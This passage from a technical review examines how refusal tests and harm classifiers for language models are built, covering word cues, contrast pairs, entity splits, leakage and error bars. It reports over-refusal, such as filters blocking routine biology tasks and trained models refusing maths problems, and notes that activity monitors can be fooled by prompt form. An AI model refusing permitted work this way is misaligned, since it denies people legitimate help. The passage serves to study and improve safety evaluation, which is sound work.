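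They also tried the reverse, adding an unrelated harm word to the end of prompts that all eight models had answered, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. In a smaller test on harmless prompts that Qwen3.5 4B almost never refused, the ten words with the strongest effect raised refusals by 37 points more than neutral words did.

These results do not show that the models react to a word regardless of the rest of the prompt. In almost 99% of the refusals in the smaller test, Qwen treated the added word as part of the request. A prompt that ends with the name of a crime for no apparent reason is hard to interpret, and some caution may be sensible. The replacement results are better evidence because those prompts kept their meaning and still read naturally, although only language models checked this.

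Zhang and colleagues advise evaluators to control for vocabulary, because a benchmark's refusal rate depends partly on which words its prompts use. In tests with held-out hazards, a model can appear to generalize better than it does if the prompts about new entities use more alarming language than the prompts about familiar ones. If the prompts about new entities use milder language, the gap in refusal rates will look too large.

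Removing the words that look alarming would not be enough. The researchers guessed which words would make a model less likely to refuse, and every guess was wrong. The effects also varied by model. When the researchers ranked the vocabulary by its effect on each model, the rankings for the other seven models correlated with the ranking for Qwen3.5 4B at 0.36 to 0.76. A tester who balances the vocabulary for one model may therefore leave it unbalanced for another.

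Contrast pairs avoid much of this difficulty. A word that appears in both requests can't alone explain why a model refuses one and answers the other. Only the edited words can still affect refusal independently of the harm, so it helps to use many pairs with different edits.

### Harmless leftovers of harmful requests

A model can learn to associate refusal with ordinary words as well as alarming ones. To measure this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request about opening one and retrieving documents legally.

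An open model refused 3.6% of these leftovers before safety training. After training, it refused all of them if the training data contained only refusals, and 71% if the data also included general harmless examples. The researchers then reworded the leftovers in three steps, each further from the original text. With the mixed training data, the model refused 71% after the first step, 64% after the second and 45% after the third.

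The 100% figure means little, because training only on refusals gives a model no examples of requests it should answer. Even the 71% may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. In a related experiment, the same model refused 96% of school maths problems after training that included about 22,000 general harmless examples. The drop in refusals as requests were reworded is stronger evidence that the model had learned something specific to the training requests, although the last rewordings are also vaguer and may sound less risky.

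The researchers replaced the 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 built from the leftovers, so that the model saw similar wording with and without the harm. Refusals of maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, so the few closely matched examples taught the model far more about what to answer than the many unrelated ones had. However, harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8%.

### Keeping the event and changing the request

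*Safety for Whom?* uses this kind of matching in a test with 1,539 held-out pairs of requests, each about one named event, institution or policy. In one pair, both requests concern the Australian Border Force and a refugee policy from 2020. The harmless request asks what role the agency played in carrying out the policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. A model that refuses whenever someone mentions the policy will get only the harmful request right.

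As described earlier, adding the harmless halves of similar pairs to the training data cut refusals on the harmless side from 33% to 4%, while refusals on the harmful side fell from 92% to 88%. These rates also limit how many pairs the model can have got entirely right:

*h* + *b* − 1 ≤ share of pairs entirely right ≤ the smaller of *h* and *b*

Here *h* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and *b* is the share of harmless ones that it answers. Before the change, the model could have got at most 67% of the pairs right. Afterwards it got at least 84% right (0.88 + 0.96 − 1), so it improved even under the least favourable assumption. A second model with similar training changed in the same direction, refusing 29% of harmless requests, down from 82%, and 81% of harmful ones, down from 85%.

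However, the two halves differ in form as well as purpose. In the published examples, the harmless requests are questions that begin with "What", and the harmful ones are instructions to advocate something or write an argument. A model could pass by refusing every instruction to write persuasively, including one to write an argument for recycling. A model that passes is therefore not reacting to the event, but it may still be reacting to the form of the request. One harmless example is also about a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened. If a model points this out instead of answering, a judge might count the response as a refusal.

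### Classifiers that learned the template

Contrast pairs can also reveal faults in classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity for signs of harm. These classifiers often detect harm with nearly perfect accuracy, as in the tests for a harm signal shared across categories. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines what such classifiers learn.

Researchers recorded the activity of three open models as each finished processing a prompt, and trained classifiers on it to tell malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. The classifiers were between 98.6% and 100% accurate on the malicious collections used in training. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in the malicious prompts with harmless ones but keep the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still labelled between 63% and 92% of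 the new versions malicious, depending on the model and the collections of prompts, whereas a classifier that had learned to detect harm should have labelled them harmless.

To find the cue the classifiers were using, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmless versions in a different form with the same meaning. The classifiers then got 83–100% right. The prompts were harmless before and after rewriting, so the classifiers must have been relying largely on form. They also labelled 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts malicious, so words mattered as well.

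The classifiers could succeed this way because the two kinds of training prompt differed in style. A simple program that counted words and short phrases could usually tell them apart with more than 95% accuracy. The style also varied between collections of malicious prompts. Classifiers trained on one collection recognised at most 43% of the prompts in two others, and in one case none.

The experiment shows that a filter built this way would block many harmless requests, but it does not establish that the models themselves refuse because of a template. Their activity may also contain a good signal of harm that the classifiers did not need, and their refusals may depend on that signal.

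Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harm, because the models labelled 96.5–100% of prompts correctly when asked directly. But this test used the original collections, where the malicious and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart. They do not report this test for the cleaned prompts, so it is unclear whether the models would have succeeded where the classifiers failed.

Sending a model the cleaned prompts and counting how many it refuses shows whether a template triggers the model's own refusals. The filing cabinet experiment comes close to this test, and the model refused most of the harmless versions, at least soon after safety training on the originals.

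He, Sel and colleagues (2026) report in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that classifiers raise false alarms over sensitive terms even when trained on harmless specialist text. They also report that requiring several pieces of evidence in a conversation reduces these false alarms.

### Alarming names in routine biology

Biologists often need to mention toxins and dangerous diseases, so a system that refuses because of such words can obstruct a lot of legitimate work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* has 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional high-risk tasks. Many of the routine tasks contain alarming words. One asks for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as in antivenom research. The high-risk tasks avoid such words and hide the danger in the data, for example by asking for help producing a protein that the agent can identify as a toxin only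 by analysing an attached file.

The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. These refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the high-risk ones, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, not the language models. For GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

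This is good evidence that the filters are a poor guide to danger when the wording is misleading. It is weaker evidence that they react to particular words, because the routine and high-risk tasks are not matched pairs and differ in much more than vocabulary. The high-risk tasks are also hard to recognise. A system may have missed one because it could not identify the protein, or because a filter ran before the agent opened the file.

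LatchBio, one of the companies behind the benchmark, later ran 40 of the routine tasks through six guard models. According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the tasks the guards refused most often all contained a recognisable disease or hazard name. Five of the six refused a task involving a mouse model of multiple sclerosis, which is not an infectious disease. Running the same tasks with the disease names replaced would show whether the names caused the refusals.

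*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses a matched design for biology. It contains 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same protein-design task, but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a serious pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from an especially dangerous organism. The researchers score a model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the riskiest ones. They also wrote 15 separate prompts that any cautious model should refuse.

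Seven of the 19 models, including Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, refused all 15 of those prompts every time. A test with only harmful requests would have rated these two equally. But Kimi also refused about 95% of the prompts in the main test. It must have refused more than 80% of those about ordinary human proteins, even if it refused every prompt about the two riskier kinds of target. Grok had the best score of all the models, 0.79 out of 1, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusals.

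Grok's score is good evidence against a template cue, since the task is the same in all three prompts. It does not rule out a reaction to the target's name, because a model that refused every prompt that named a listed organism or toxin would also get a perfect score. In the set that Weidener and colleagues print in full, the riskiest prompt describes its target as a toxin and a "select agent", the US legal term for tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. It is also debatable whether a model should refuse that prompt, because a molecule that binds to a toxin might help to neutralise it. To test for a reaction to the name, the researchers would need a clearly allowed request about each dangerous target, such as a question about when scientists discovered it.

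### Four requests for each new hazard

A test can distinguish all these explanations by combining an unseen hazard with both kinds of pair and a new phrasing. In the book-club example, the tester has asked about the murderer and the detective in *Five Little Pigs* and about the murderer in *Macbeth*. The fourth request asks for the forbidden information in new words: "Whose guilt does the last chapter of *Five Little Pigs* reveal?" The table shows how the assistant would respond to each request under each of seven simple rules.

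| What the assistant refuses | Murderer in *Five Little Pigs* | Detective in *Five Little Pigs* | Murderer in *Macbeth* | Guilt revealed in *Five Little Pigs* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any title from its training data | answers | answers | answers | answers |
| The word "murderer" | refuses | answers | refuses | answers |
| Any question of the form "Who is the … in …?" | refuses | refuses | refuses | answers |
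| Any question about a detective novel | refuses | refuses | answers | refuses |
| The word "murderer" with the title of a detective novel | refuses | answers | answers | answers |
| Any question about who committed a crime | refuses | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Giving away the solution of a detective novel | refuses | answers | answers | refuses |

No two rows are the same, so the four responses together identify the rule. The first request is an ordinary entity split and detects only the memorized list. Adding the new phrasing also detects the rules that depend on the word "murderer" or the form of the question. A tester who used only these two requests would still pass an assistant that refuses every question about detective novels, or every question about crime, and each of the two harmless requests detects one of those rules.

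For a real hazard, the tester would need a harmful request about an unseen entity, an allowed request about the same entity, the harmful request with a harmless entity substituted, and the harmful request in new words. If the entity is a poison, the allowed request might ask how doctors treat people exposed to it. The reworded request should avoid the words as well as the grammar of the training requests, or a model that reacts to one of those words will pass.

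Real models use a mix of cues, so a tester should use many sets of four and compare the refusal rates for each kind of request. For example, a model might refuse 95% of the harmful requests in familiar wording, 5% of the allowed requests about the same entities, 40% of the requests that keep the familiar wording but name a harmless entity, and 60% of the harmful requests in new words. The 5% rate means that the entities' names rarely trigger refusal by themselves. The other rates suggest that the model relies heavily on wording, but it must also use something else, because it refuses more of the reworded harmful requests than of the harmless ones in familiar wording.

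## How does leakage make a split look harder than it is?

Leakage is information about test items that reaches a model through training. If a substance in an entity split also appears in the safety data under another name, the model may refuse from memory, and the developer will overestimate how well the model handles new hazards.

Some leaks affect only the results for the leaked items. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests about entities from its safety training and 40% of requests about new ones. If a fifth of the supposedly new entities were in the training data, the measured refusal rate for new entities will be 51% (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 40), which is 11 points too high. Other leaks affect the whole test, for example when all the harmful requests share a style that the harmless ones lack.

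### Building an entity split

Suppose a school's recipe assistant must refuse to give recipes that contain tree nuts. Its developer wants to train it on some nuts and test it on others.

The developer starts by listing every nut in the training data. Most requests name one, but a request for marzipan is about almonds without mentioning them. The developer also checks the responses, because a refusal that says "I can't help with nuts such as almonds or pecans" teaches the assistant about pecans even if no request does. A language model can find most of these nuts, but it will miss some. A missed nut may end up in the test as a supposedly new one, whereas a nut wrongly added to the list removes one possible test item.

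The next step is to give all the names of a nut one identifier. "Hazelnut", "filbert", *Corylus avellana* and their equivalents in other languages all refer to the same thing. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a large collection of translated training text, warns that translated test items can escape simple text searches and still raise scores. Merging can also go too far. A water chestnut is a vegetable, so merging it with the chestnut would label a harmless food as a nut. Software can convert many notations for molecules into a standard form, but brand names need a lookup table. A medicine and its salt may also have different identifiers, though a tester would want to treat them as one.

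The developer then groups close relatives. Cashews and pistachios belong to the same plant family, as do walnuts and pecans, and people allergic to one of a pair are often allergic to the other. If walnuts are in the training set, pecans are a fairly easy test. It is hard to decide where a group ends. If the rule joins any two items above some level of similarity, a chain of similar pairs can link items that have little in common, and a low threshold may put everything in a single group that cannot be split. A high threshold leaves near-copies on both sides of the split, which is the problem that scaffold splits try to solve for molecules.

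Finally, the developer assigns each whole group at random to training or testing. The harmless requests must follow their nut, so a question about where hazelnuts grow belongs on the same side as a request for hazelnut cake. A recipe with both walnuts and pistachios fits on neither side if the two are in different groups, and the developer has to discard it. The result might look like this:

| Nut | Other names and products | Group | Side |
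|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | marzipan, frangipane | almond | training |
| Walnut | *Juglans regia* | walnut and pecan | training |
| Pecan | *Carya illinoinensis* | walnut and pecan | training |
| Hazelnut | filbert, cobnut, gianduja | hazelnut | test |
| Cashew | *Anacardium occidentale* | cashew and pistachio | test |
| Pistachio | *Pistacia vera* | cashew and pistachio | test |

Randomly assigning individual examples to splits can cause leakage even without aliases or relatives, because a dataset may contain the same prompt several times with different responses. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, removed between 263 and 282 of their 10,931 training examples, depending on the model, because the same prompts also appeared in the validation or test data.

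### Searching for what remains

After the split, the developer searches the training data for every name on the test side. This catches earlier mistakes, such as failing to connect a recipe for gianduja, a hazelnut chocolate, with hazelnuts. If a name turns up, the developer removes the training example or drops the test item.

Many published checks compare whole prompts instead of entities, which is not enough for an entity split. *HARC* (2026), on a method of safety training, reports that one of its training sets "overlaps in topic but not in exact prompt" with its tests of attacks. That rules out word-for-word memorization, but the same entities could still appear in both. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open language models, reports a search of all the training data for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that also occur in test questions. It states that this method will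 not find an item that someone has paraphrased or translated.

Such searches can miss a very large number of items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for problems equivalent to those in two programming tests. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the training texts closest to each test problem, and had a language model judge whether the two were equivalent. They then ran standard decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, and together the methods removed 10.9% for one test and 0.6% for the other.

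Their definition of a duplicate is broad. It includes any training problem whose solution would be enough to solve the test problem. A method designed to find copied text is unlikely to catch all of these. But the broad definition suits an entity split, where a training request about a filbert, another name for a hazelnut, counts as a leak however little it resembles the test request about a hazelnut.

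A tester who checks only the closest training text will miss most of the overlap. For the harder programming test, that text was a duplicate for 28.4% of problems, but 75.9% had at least one duplicate among their 100 closest texts in each training dataset.

### How the source becomes a hidden cue

A split with no shared entities can still leak if the harmful and harmless requests come from different sources. SafeMolBench may have this problem. For example, if a language model wrote all the nut requests and real cooks wrote all the others, the assistant could learn to refuse requests written in the language model's style.

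*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this kind of cue can affect a score. It combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. Some datasets contain harmful requests, jailbreaks, or instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails. Others contain ordinary questions and business correspondence. Fomin trained classifiers to detect the malicious prompts from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them in two ways.

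Ordinary five-fold cross-validation divides all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains on all the datasets but one and tests on that one. The score is again AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt is ranked above a random harmless one.

The AUC fell from 0.996 under cross-validation to 0.912 when the whole dataset was withheld, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 4 to 88 in 1,000. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models. Some of the gap may come from the calculation, because the 0.912 figure combines scores from classifiers trained on different data, and some classifiers may give generally higher scores than others.

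Accuracy also drops sharply on some individual datasets. On one collection of attempts to extract a password, accuracy was 99.5% when other prompts from the collection were in the training data and 79.4% when none were. On emails from the energy company Enron, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%. On another dataset it fell by only 1.2 points, so the drop for one source does not predict the drop for another.

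Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can therefore label a prompt from any of these datasets correctly by identifying its source, regardless of what the prompt asks for. The source is easy to identify, since a separate classifier named the correct dataset 96.6% of the time.

Single-label datasets explain at most part of the gap. Across five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, withholding the dataset still lowered accuracy by an average of 12.5 points. When Fomin removed 14 internal features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC hardly changed, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the removed features cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data changed accuracy by between −1.75 and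 +0.7 points, so fixing the data seems wiser than relying on a training method.

For the nut assistant, this means having the same writers produce the harmful and harmless requests. The developer can also add a second test written by different people. If the assistant refuses requests involving new nuts in the first test but not in the second, it has probably learned something about the first writers' style.

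### Withholding a dataset or a type of attack

Fomin also withheld whole types of attack, removing every dataset of a given type at once. The table compares the accuracy of the two methods.

| Type of prompt | One dataset withheld | Whole type withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

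Only harmful requests show a large difference. These requests come from two similar datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, so when Fomin withheld one, the other still provided prompts similar to those in the test. Leaving out one dataset is therefore a weak test if another was made in much the same way.

These types are kinds of attack, not hazard categories. "Harmful requests" covers hazards from weapons to fraud, so the 44.6% measures how well a classifier trained on jailbreaks and hidden instructions recognises plain harmful requests.

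Withholding a whole dataset can also leave copies of its prompts in other datasets. In Fomin's audit, 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset. Removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap.

### Why one overlap figure can mislead

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually detailed audit of overlap. Its guard model for household robots receives a picture of a scene and a proposed action, and predicts whether the action would be dangerous. For example, watering a plant is dangerous if a power strip is directly below it, but moving the power strip away is not.

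The researchers trained the model on about 15,000 examples with computer-generated pictures. They tested it on 563 held-out examples made the same way and on 329 separate examples with real photographs. They then measured how much of each test also appeared in the training data.

| What the audit compared | Held-out set | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that occurred in training | 80% | 83% |
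| Action templates with an exact match in training | 53% | 30% |
| Action templates with a close match (similarity of at least 0.85) | 96% | 89% |
| Combined hazard and action with a close match (at least 0.85) | 10% | 9% |
| Combined hazard and action with a looser match (at least 0.60) | 93% | 90% |

An action template is an action with the object removed, such as "pick up [object]". Similarity measures how close two sentences are in meaning, where 1 means identical.

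In Choi and colleagues' comparison, 10% of held-out scenarios closely resemble a training scenario at a similarity threshold of 0.85, but 93% do at a lower threshold. They use the 10% figure to conclude that the vast majority of test scenarios contain hazard patterns the model never saw. That conclusion needs evidence that pairs below 0.85 involve different hazards. Two scenarios with a similarity of 0.75 could describe unrelated kitchen accidents, or the same accident with a kettle instead of a toaster. To choose a threshold, people would have to read pairs at each level of similarity and decide which ones involve the same danger.

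About 20% of the distinct objects in the held-out set never occurred in training, but the share of scenarios containing a new object could be much smaller if each new object appears in one scenario and each familiar one in many. The danger in the scenarios also usually comes from a relation between objects, so an unfamiliar appliance next to water may still be a familiar hazard.

The audit is most useful when its measurements are read separately. It shows that the test contains few near-copies of training scenarios, but most of its objects and nearly all its actions are familiar from training. A refusal test could likewise report overlap with training separately for phrasings, entities and requested actions, preferably as shares of test requests.

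The published scores suggest how much the resemblance to training helped. Training raised the larger guard model's accuracy by 12.9 points on the held-out set but by only 7.0 on the real photographs. The smaller model gained 8.9 and 4.4 points. Comparing gains is fairer than comparing final scores, because the photographs were also harder for models without this training. But the difference in gains may be due as much to the change from generated pictures to photographs as to shared hazards.

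### Can a classifier show that a test is new?

Kumar and colleagues used a classifier two-sample test to check whether their test prompts differed from their training prompts. They trained a classifier to tell which set a prompt came from. If the sets are alike, the classifier can only guess, and its AUC is about 0.5.

When Kumar and colleagues split the training data in half and compared the halves, the AUC was 0.503. When they compared the training data with three public safety tests, it was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. The tests clearly differ from the training data in some way, and Kumar and colleagues cite this to support their claim that the prompts come from a different distribution.

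But the result does not show that the hazards are new. Fomin's classifiers could identify the source of a prompt almost every time, so a high AUC may reflect only differences in writing style between the datasets. Kumar and colleagues' labels show that every harm category in the tests also occurs in training. Illegal activity accounts for 26% of the training prompts and 25% of the test prompts, while malware and cyberattacks account for 2% and 12%. The mix of categories differs, but a model could do well on the tests without generalizing to a new category.

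The training method reduced harmful responses by almost the same proportion in categories with little training data (75%) as in the others (73%). The drop in percentage points was larger in the first group, 22 compared with 12, because that group had more harmful responses to begin with. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that the method helped most where the model had seen least.

The two-sample test is more informative about an entity split if the tester first replaces every entity with the same placeholder. In the nut example, "How do I make hazelnut cake?" and "How do I make almond cake?" both become "How do I make X cake?" The classifier should then be unable to separate training requests from test requests. If it still can, the two sets differ in something besides the nuts, and that difference could explain a drop in refusal.

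### Filtering a category out of the training data

In a category split, the tester has to find training examples that belong mainly to one category but also touch on the one held out. For their experiments on refusal across hazard categories, Del Pinal and colleagues used two language models, Claude and Gemini, to check 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content. They removed the two prompts flagged and chose 500 of the rest for training. The same check of 700 prompts about illegal acts found no misinformation.

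The low counts are encouraging, but they could mean either that the data was clean or that the filter missed things. A tester can find out by planting prompts that do contain the forbidden content and counting how many the filter catches. If it catches a share *s* of them, then:

expected number still in the data ≈ number found · (1 − *s*) / *s*

With two prompts found and a filter that catches 80%, about half a prompt would remain on average, which is too little to matter. The formula doesn't help when the filter finds nothing, as with misinformation, because a filter that misses everything would give the same result. The planted prompts are then the only evidence that the filter works. The formula also assumes that the planted prompts are as hard to spot as the real ones. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found that it rarely missed a close equivalent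 but missed 30% of one less direct kind of duplicate.

Fraud usually involves lying, so whether a prompt about fraud contains misinformation also depends on how broadly the filter's instructions define that term.

Del Pinal and colleagues say the check guarantees that the models trained on harassment were never exposed to any chemical or biological content during training. This can only be true of the safety training, because the underlying model, Mistral 7B, had already been trained on a large body of text that nobody filtered for this experiment.

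### Leakage that outsiders cannot remove

An entity split leaks if pretraining text shows the model what to refuse. This text could include published safety tests, news reports about chatbots declining certain questions, and conversations in which an older model refused. Knowing the entities from pretraining is not itself a leak, because the split relies on that knowledge.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which introduces a search tool for internet-sized collections of text, describes several ways test questions get into training data. Some tests took their questions from the web. Some websites reuse test questions in their own quizzes, and blogs and research papers quote them as examples. *K2-Horizon* describes another way, in which developers generate artificial training data from test problems.

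Public test questions can end up in training data even when developers check for them. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic test in one of Olmo 3's later training datasets. The developers had searched for overlap and reported results on that test. They have since fixed the error.

Removing the exact items that leaked may not make the rest of a test clean. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other. When reworded questions made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, a more realistic rate, the gain on the unseen half was still 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that were merely similar to the questions made little difference. The effect varied from test to test, and nobody has shown that it is as large for refusal.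 If it is, a developer who trains on part of a public refusal test can't use the rest as a clean test.

Earlier safety training is easier to detect, because researchers can measure how often the model refuses the test requests before they train it further. Del Pinal and colleagues' starting model refused hardly any, so little of its later refusal could have come from earlier training. Kumar and colleagues started from open models that other people had modified to remove the refusal behaviour. These models gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of the test prompts, depending on the model and the test, so some refusal remained. They may also have retained traces of what they used to refuse, which could make the behaviour easier to relearn.

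For a commercial model, outsiders can only look for signs of exposure, and these are easy to misread. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector scored perfectly on a test that overlaps with public data but scored zero on 200 newer prompts, and interprets this as memorization. But in Fomin's study, what appears to be the same detector caught every attempt to extract a password and scored zero on plain harmful requests. It detects attacks on a model's instructions, so it may have failed on the newer prompts because they were a different task.

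### Comparing the remedies

The table compares four ways to avoid leakage from sources that the tester doesn't control.

| Remedy | Are the entities certain to be new? | Are the hazards real? | Can outsiders use it on commercial models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless stand-in concept | The refusal rule is almost certainly new | No | Only if they can train the model |
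| Invented entities | Yes, if the names are unused | No | Yes |
| Hazards newer than the model | Yes, if the dates are right | Yes | Yes, but there are few |

A private test set keeps the exact prompts out of training, but the model may already have learned to refuse the entities in them, so a secret question about a famous poison still belongs in a paraphrase split. Prompts also become less secret with use, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer. Readers cannot check whether secret prompts are harder than public ones. In Young's comparison of guard models, the smallest drop in accuracy from published to new prompts was 6.5 points. That model may have had little exposure to the published prompts, but a model that does poorly on published prompts also has less accuracy to lose.

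Harmless stand-ins, such as nuts or the rivers in SELECT, give the researcher the most control, so they are the best choice for comparing training methods, but results from them may understate how well refusal spreads among real hazards.

With invented entities, a tester can test a commercial model on something that nobody could have put in its training data. The tester makes up a name and explains it in the prompt, for example that a "tarrow" is the seed of a tree in the walnut family. As a control, the next prompt can say that a tarrow is a root vegetable, in which case the assistant should give the recipe. Any difference in refusal must come from the description, because the name is new to the model.

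The description can introduce new cues, though. If it calls an invented substance "toxic", the model may react to that word, and if the substance sounds fictional, the model may treat the request as part of a story. The test also measures whether a model can apply a rule to facts it has just read. A real user would normally give only the name, so the model would have to recall what the substance does.

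Hazards that experts recognised after a model was trained are the most realistic of the four, but they are usable as test items for the shortest time. The tester has to find new ones whenever the developer trains a new model on recent text.

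## How many entities are needed, and how should the gaps be scored?

A generalization gap is the difference between two refusal rates. Its meaning is clear only if the two sets of requests differ in only one respect, and its precision depends mostly on how many entities the test contains. For example, 1,000 prompts about 20 entities may be weaker evidence about new hazards than 100 prompts about 100 entities.

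### Changing one thing at a time

In a crossed design, the tester asks about every entity in every phrasing. Let R(phrasing, entities) be the refusal rate on harmful requests for one combination of the two. The gaps are then:

- phrasing gap = R(familiar phrasing, trained entities) − R(new phrasing, trained entities)
- entity gap = R(new phrasing, trained entities) − R(new phrasing, new entities)
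- category gap = R(new phrasing, new entities) − R(new phrasing, new entities from a held-out category)

Both refusal rates in the category gap are measured on new entities, so only the category differs between them. The table gives invented refusal rates for one model.

| Harmful requests | Trained entities | New entities, trained category | New entities, held-out category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar phrasing | 98% | 88% | 76% |
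| New phrasing | 95% | 65% | 45% |

The phrasing gap is 3 points, the entity gap is 30 and the category gap is 20. They add up to the 53 points between the easiest cell and the hardest. A tester who measured only those two cells would see the total fall but could not tell how much of it came from each gap.

The size of each gap also depends on what stays fixed. With familiar phrasing, the entity gap is only 10 points, because the familiar wording triggers some refusals that the new entities alone would not. Publishing the whole table is therefore better than publishing only the three gaps.

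All the phrasings must ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this a condition for treating prompts as variants of one another.

### How caution can hide an entity gap

Suppose the developer makes this model more cautious without teaching it anything about hazards. It recognises the same harmful requests as before, but now also refuses 80% of all other requests, harmful or not.

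| Model | Harmful, trained entities | Harmful, new entities | Matched harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 65% | 0% |
| More cautious | 99% | 93% | 80% |

The cautious model refuses the 65% of requests about new entities that it recognises as harmful, plus 80% of the remaining 35%, for a total of 93%. Its entity gap is 6 points instead of 30, although it recognises new hazards no better.

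Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't solve the problem. It gives 19 and 13 points, which still differ by 6. The tester also has to divide by the share of requests that caution leaves unrefused:

recognised share = (harmful refusal rate − harmless refusal rate) / (1 − harmless refusal rate)

This gives 95% and 65% again. The formula assumes that the model is as likely to refuse a hazard it doesn't recognise as a matched harmless request, so the harmless requests for new entities should also involve unfamiliar names. The result becomes unreliable when the model refuses most harmless requests. If it refuses 80% of them, an error of one point in the harmful rate becomes five points in the recognised share. For a model that refuses everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is appropriate because that model's refusals don't show what it recognises.

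The trained chemistry model refused 99% and 96% of harmful requests in the two input forms when SafeMolBench tested it with new molecules and new instructions. It also refused 30% and 25% of requests for procedures involving harmless molecules. Correcting for those refusals gives about 99% and 95%, so general caution explains little of the model's success on that test.

### Why extra phrasings add so little

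Suppose a test covers 20 new entities with 50 phrasings of each, and the model refuses 900 of the 1,000 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the standard error, which measures how far a result tends to differ from the true value by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. But prompts about the same entity may not be independent, because a model that doesn't recognise the entity as dangerous may answer most of the 50 prompts about it.

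Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of prompts per entity, and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same entity. It is 0 if prompts about one entity are no more alike in outcome than prompts about different entities, and 1 if all prompts about an entity have the same outcome. With 50 phrasings and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 1,000 prompts then give about as much information as 39 independent ones (1,000 / 25.5), and the standard error is about 4.8 points. The table shows the results for other combinations at the same *ρ*.

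| New entities | Phrasings of each | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts | Standard error at 90% refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 40 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 | 1.2 points |

Writing 19,000 more prompts about the same 20 entities adds the equivalent of less than one independent prompt. In the extreme case, a blocklist refuser refuses either every request about an entity or none, so *ρ* is 1 and the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to exactly 20 independent ones. Extra phrasings are therefore least useful for detecting blocklist refusal, the fault that an entity split is meant to find.

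The value of *ρ* varies widely between tests. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, reports 0.26 for repeated answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about maintaining industrial machines, has about 45 variants of each rule, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. Correcting for these correlations widened the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 points to 7.5. Neither test measures refusal, so a tester should estimate *ρ* from the refusal results.

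*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a related method, clustered standard errors, which estimates the correlation directly from the data. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Miller also advises reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. In a refusal test, each cluster is an entity or a group of closely similar entities.

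Even this correction is too optimistic for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that both ordinary and clustered methods gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. If a model refuses everything, the ordinary method gives a margin of error of zero. For clustered data, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster was reliable at every size they tried.

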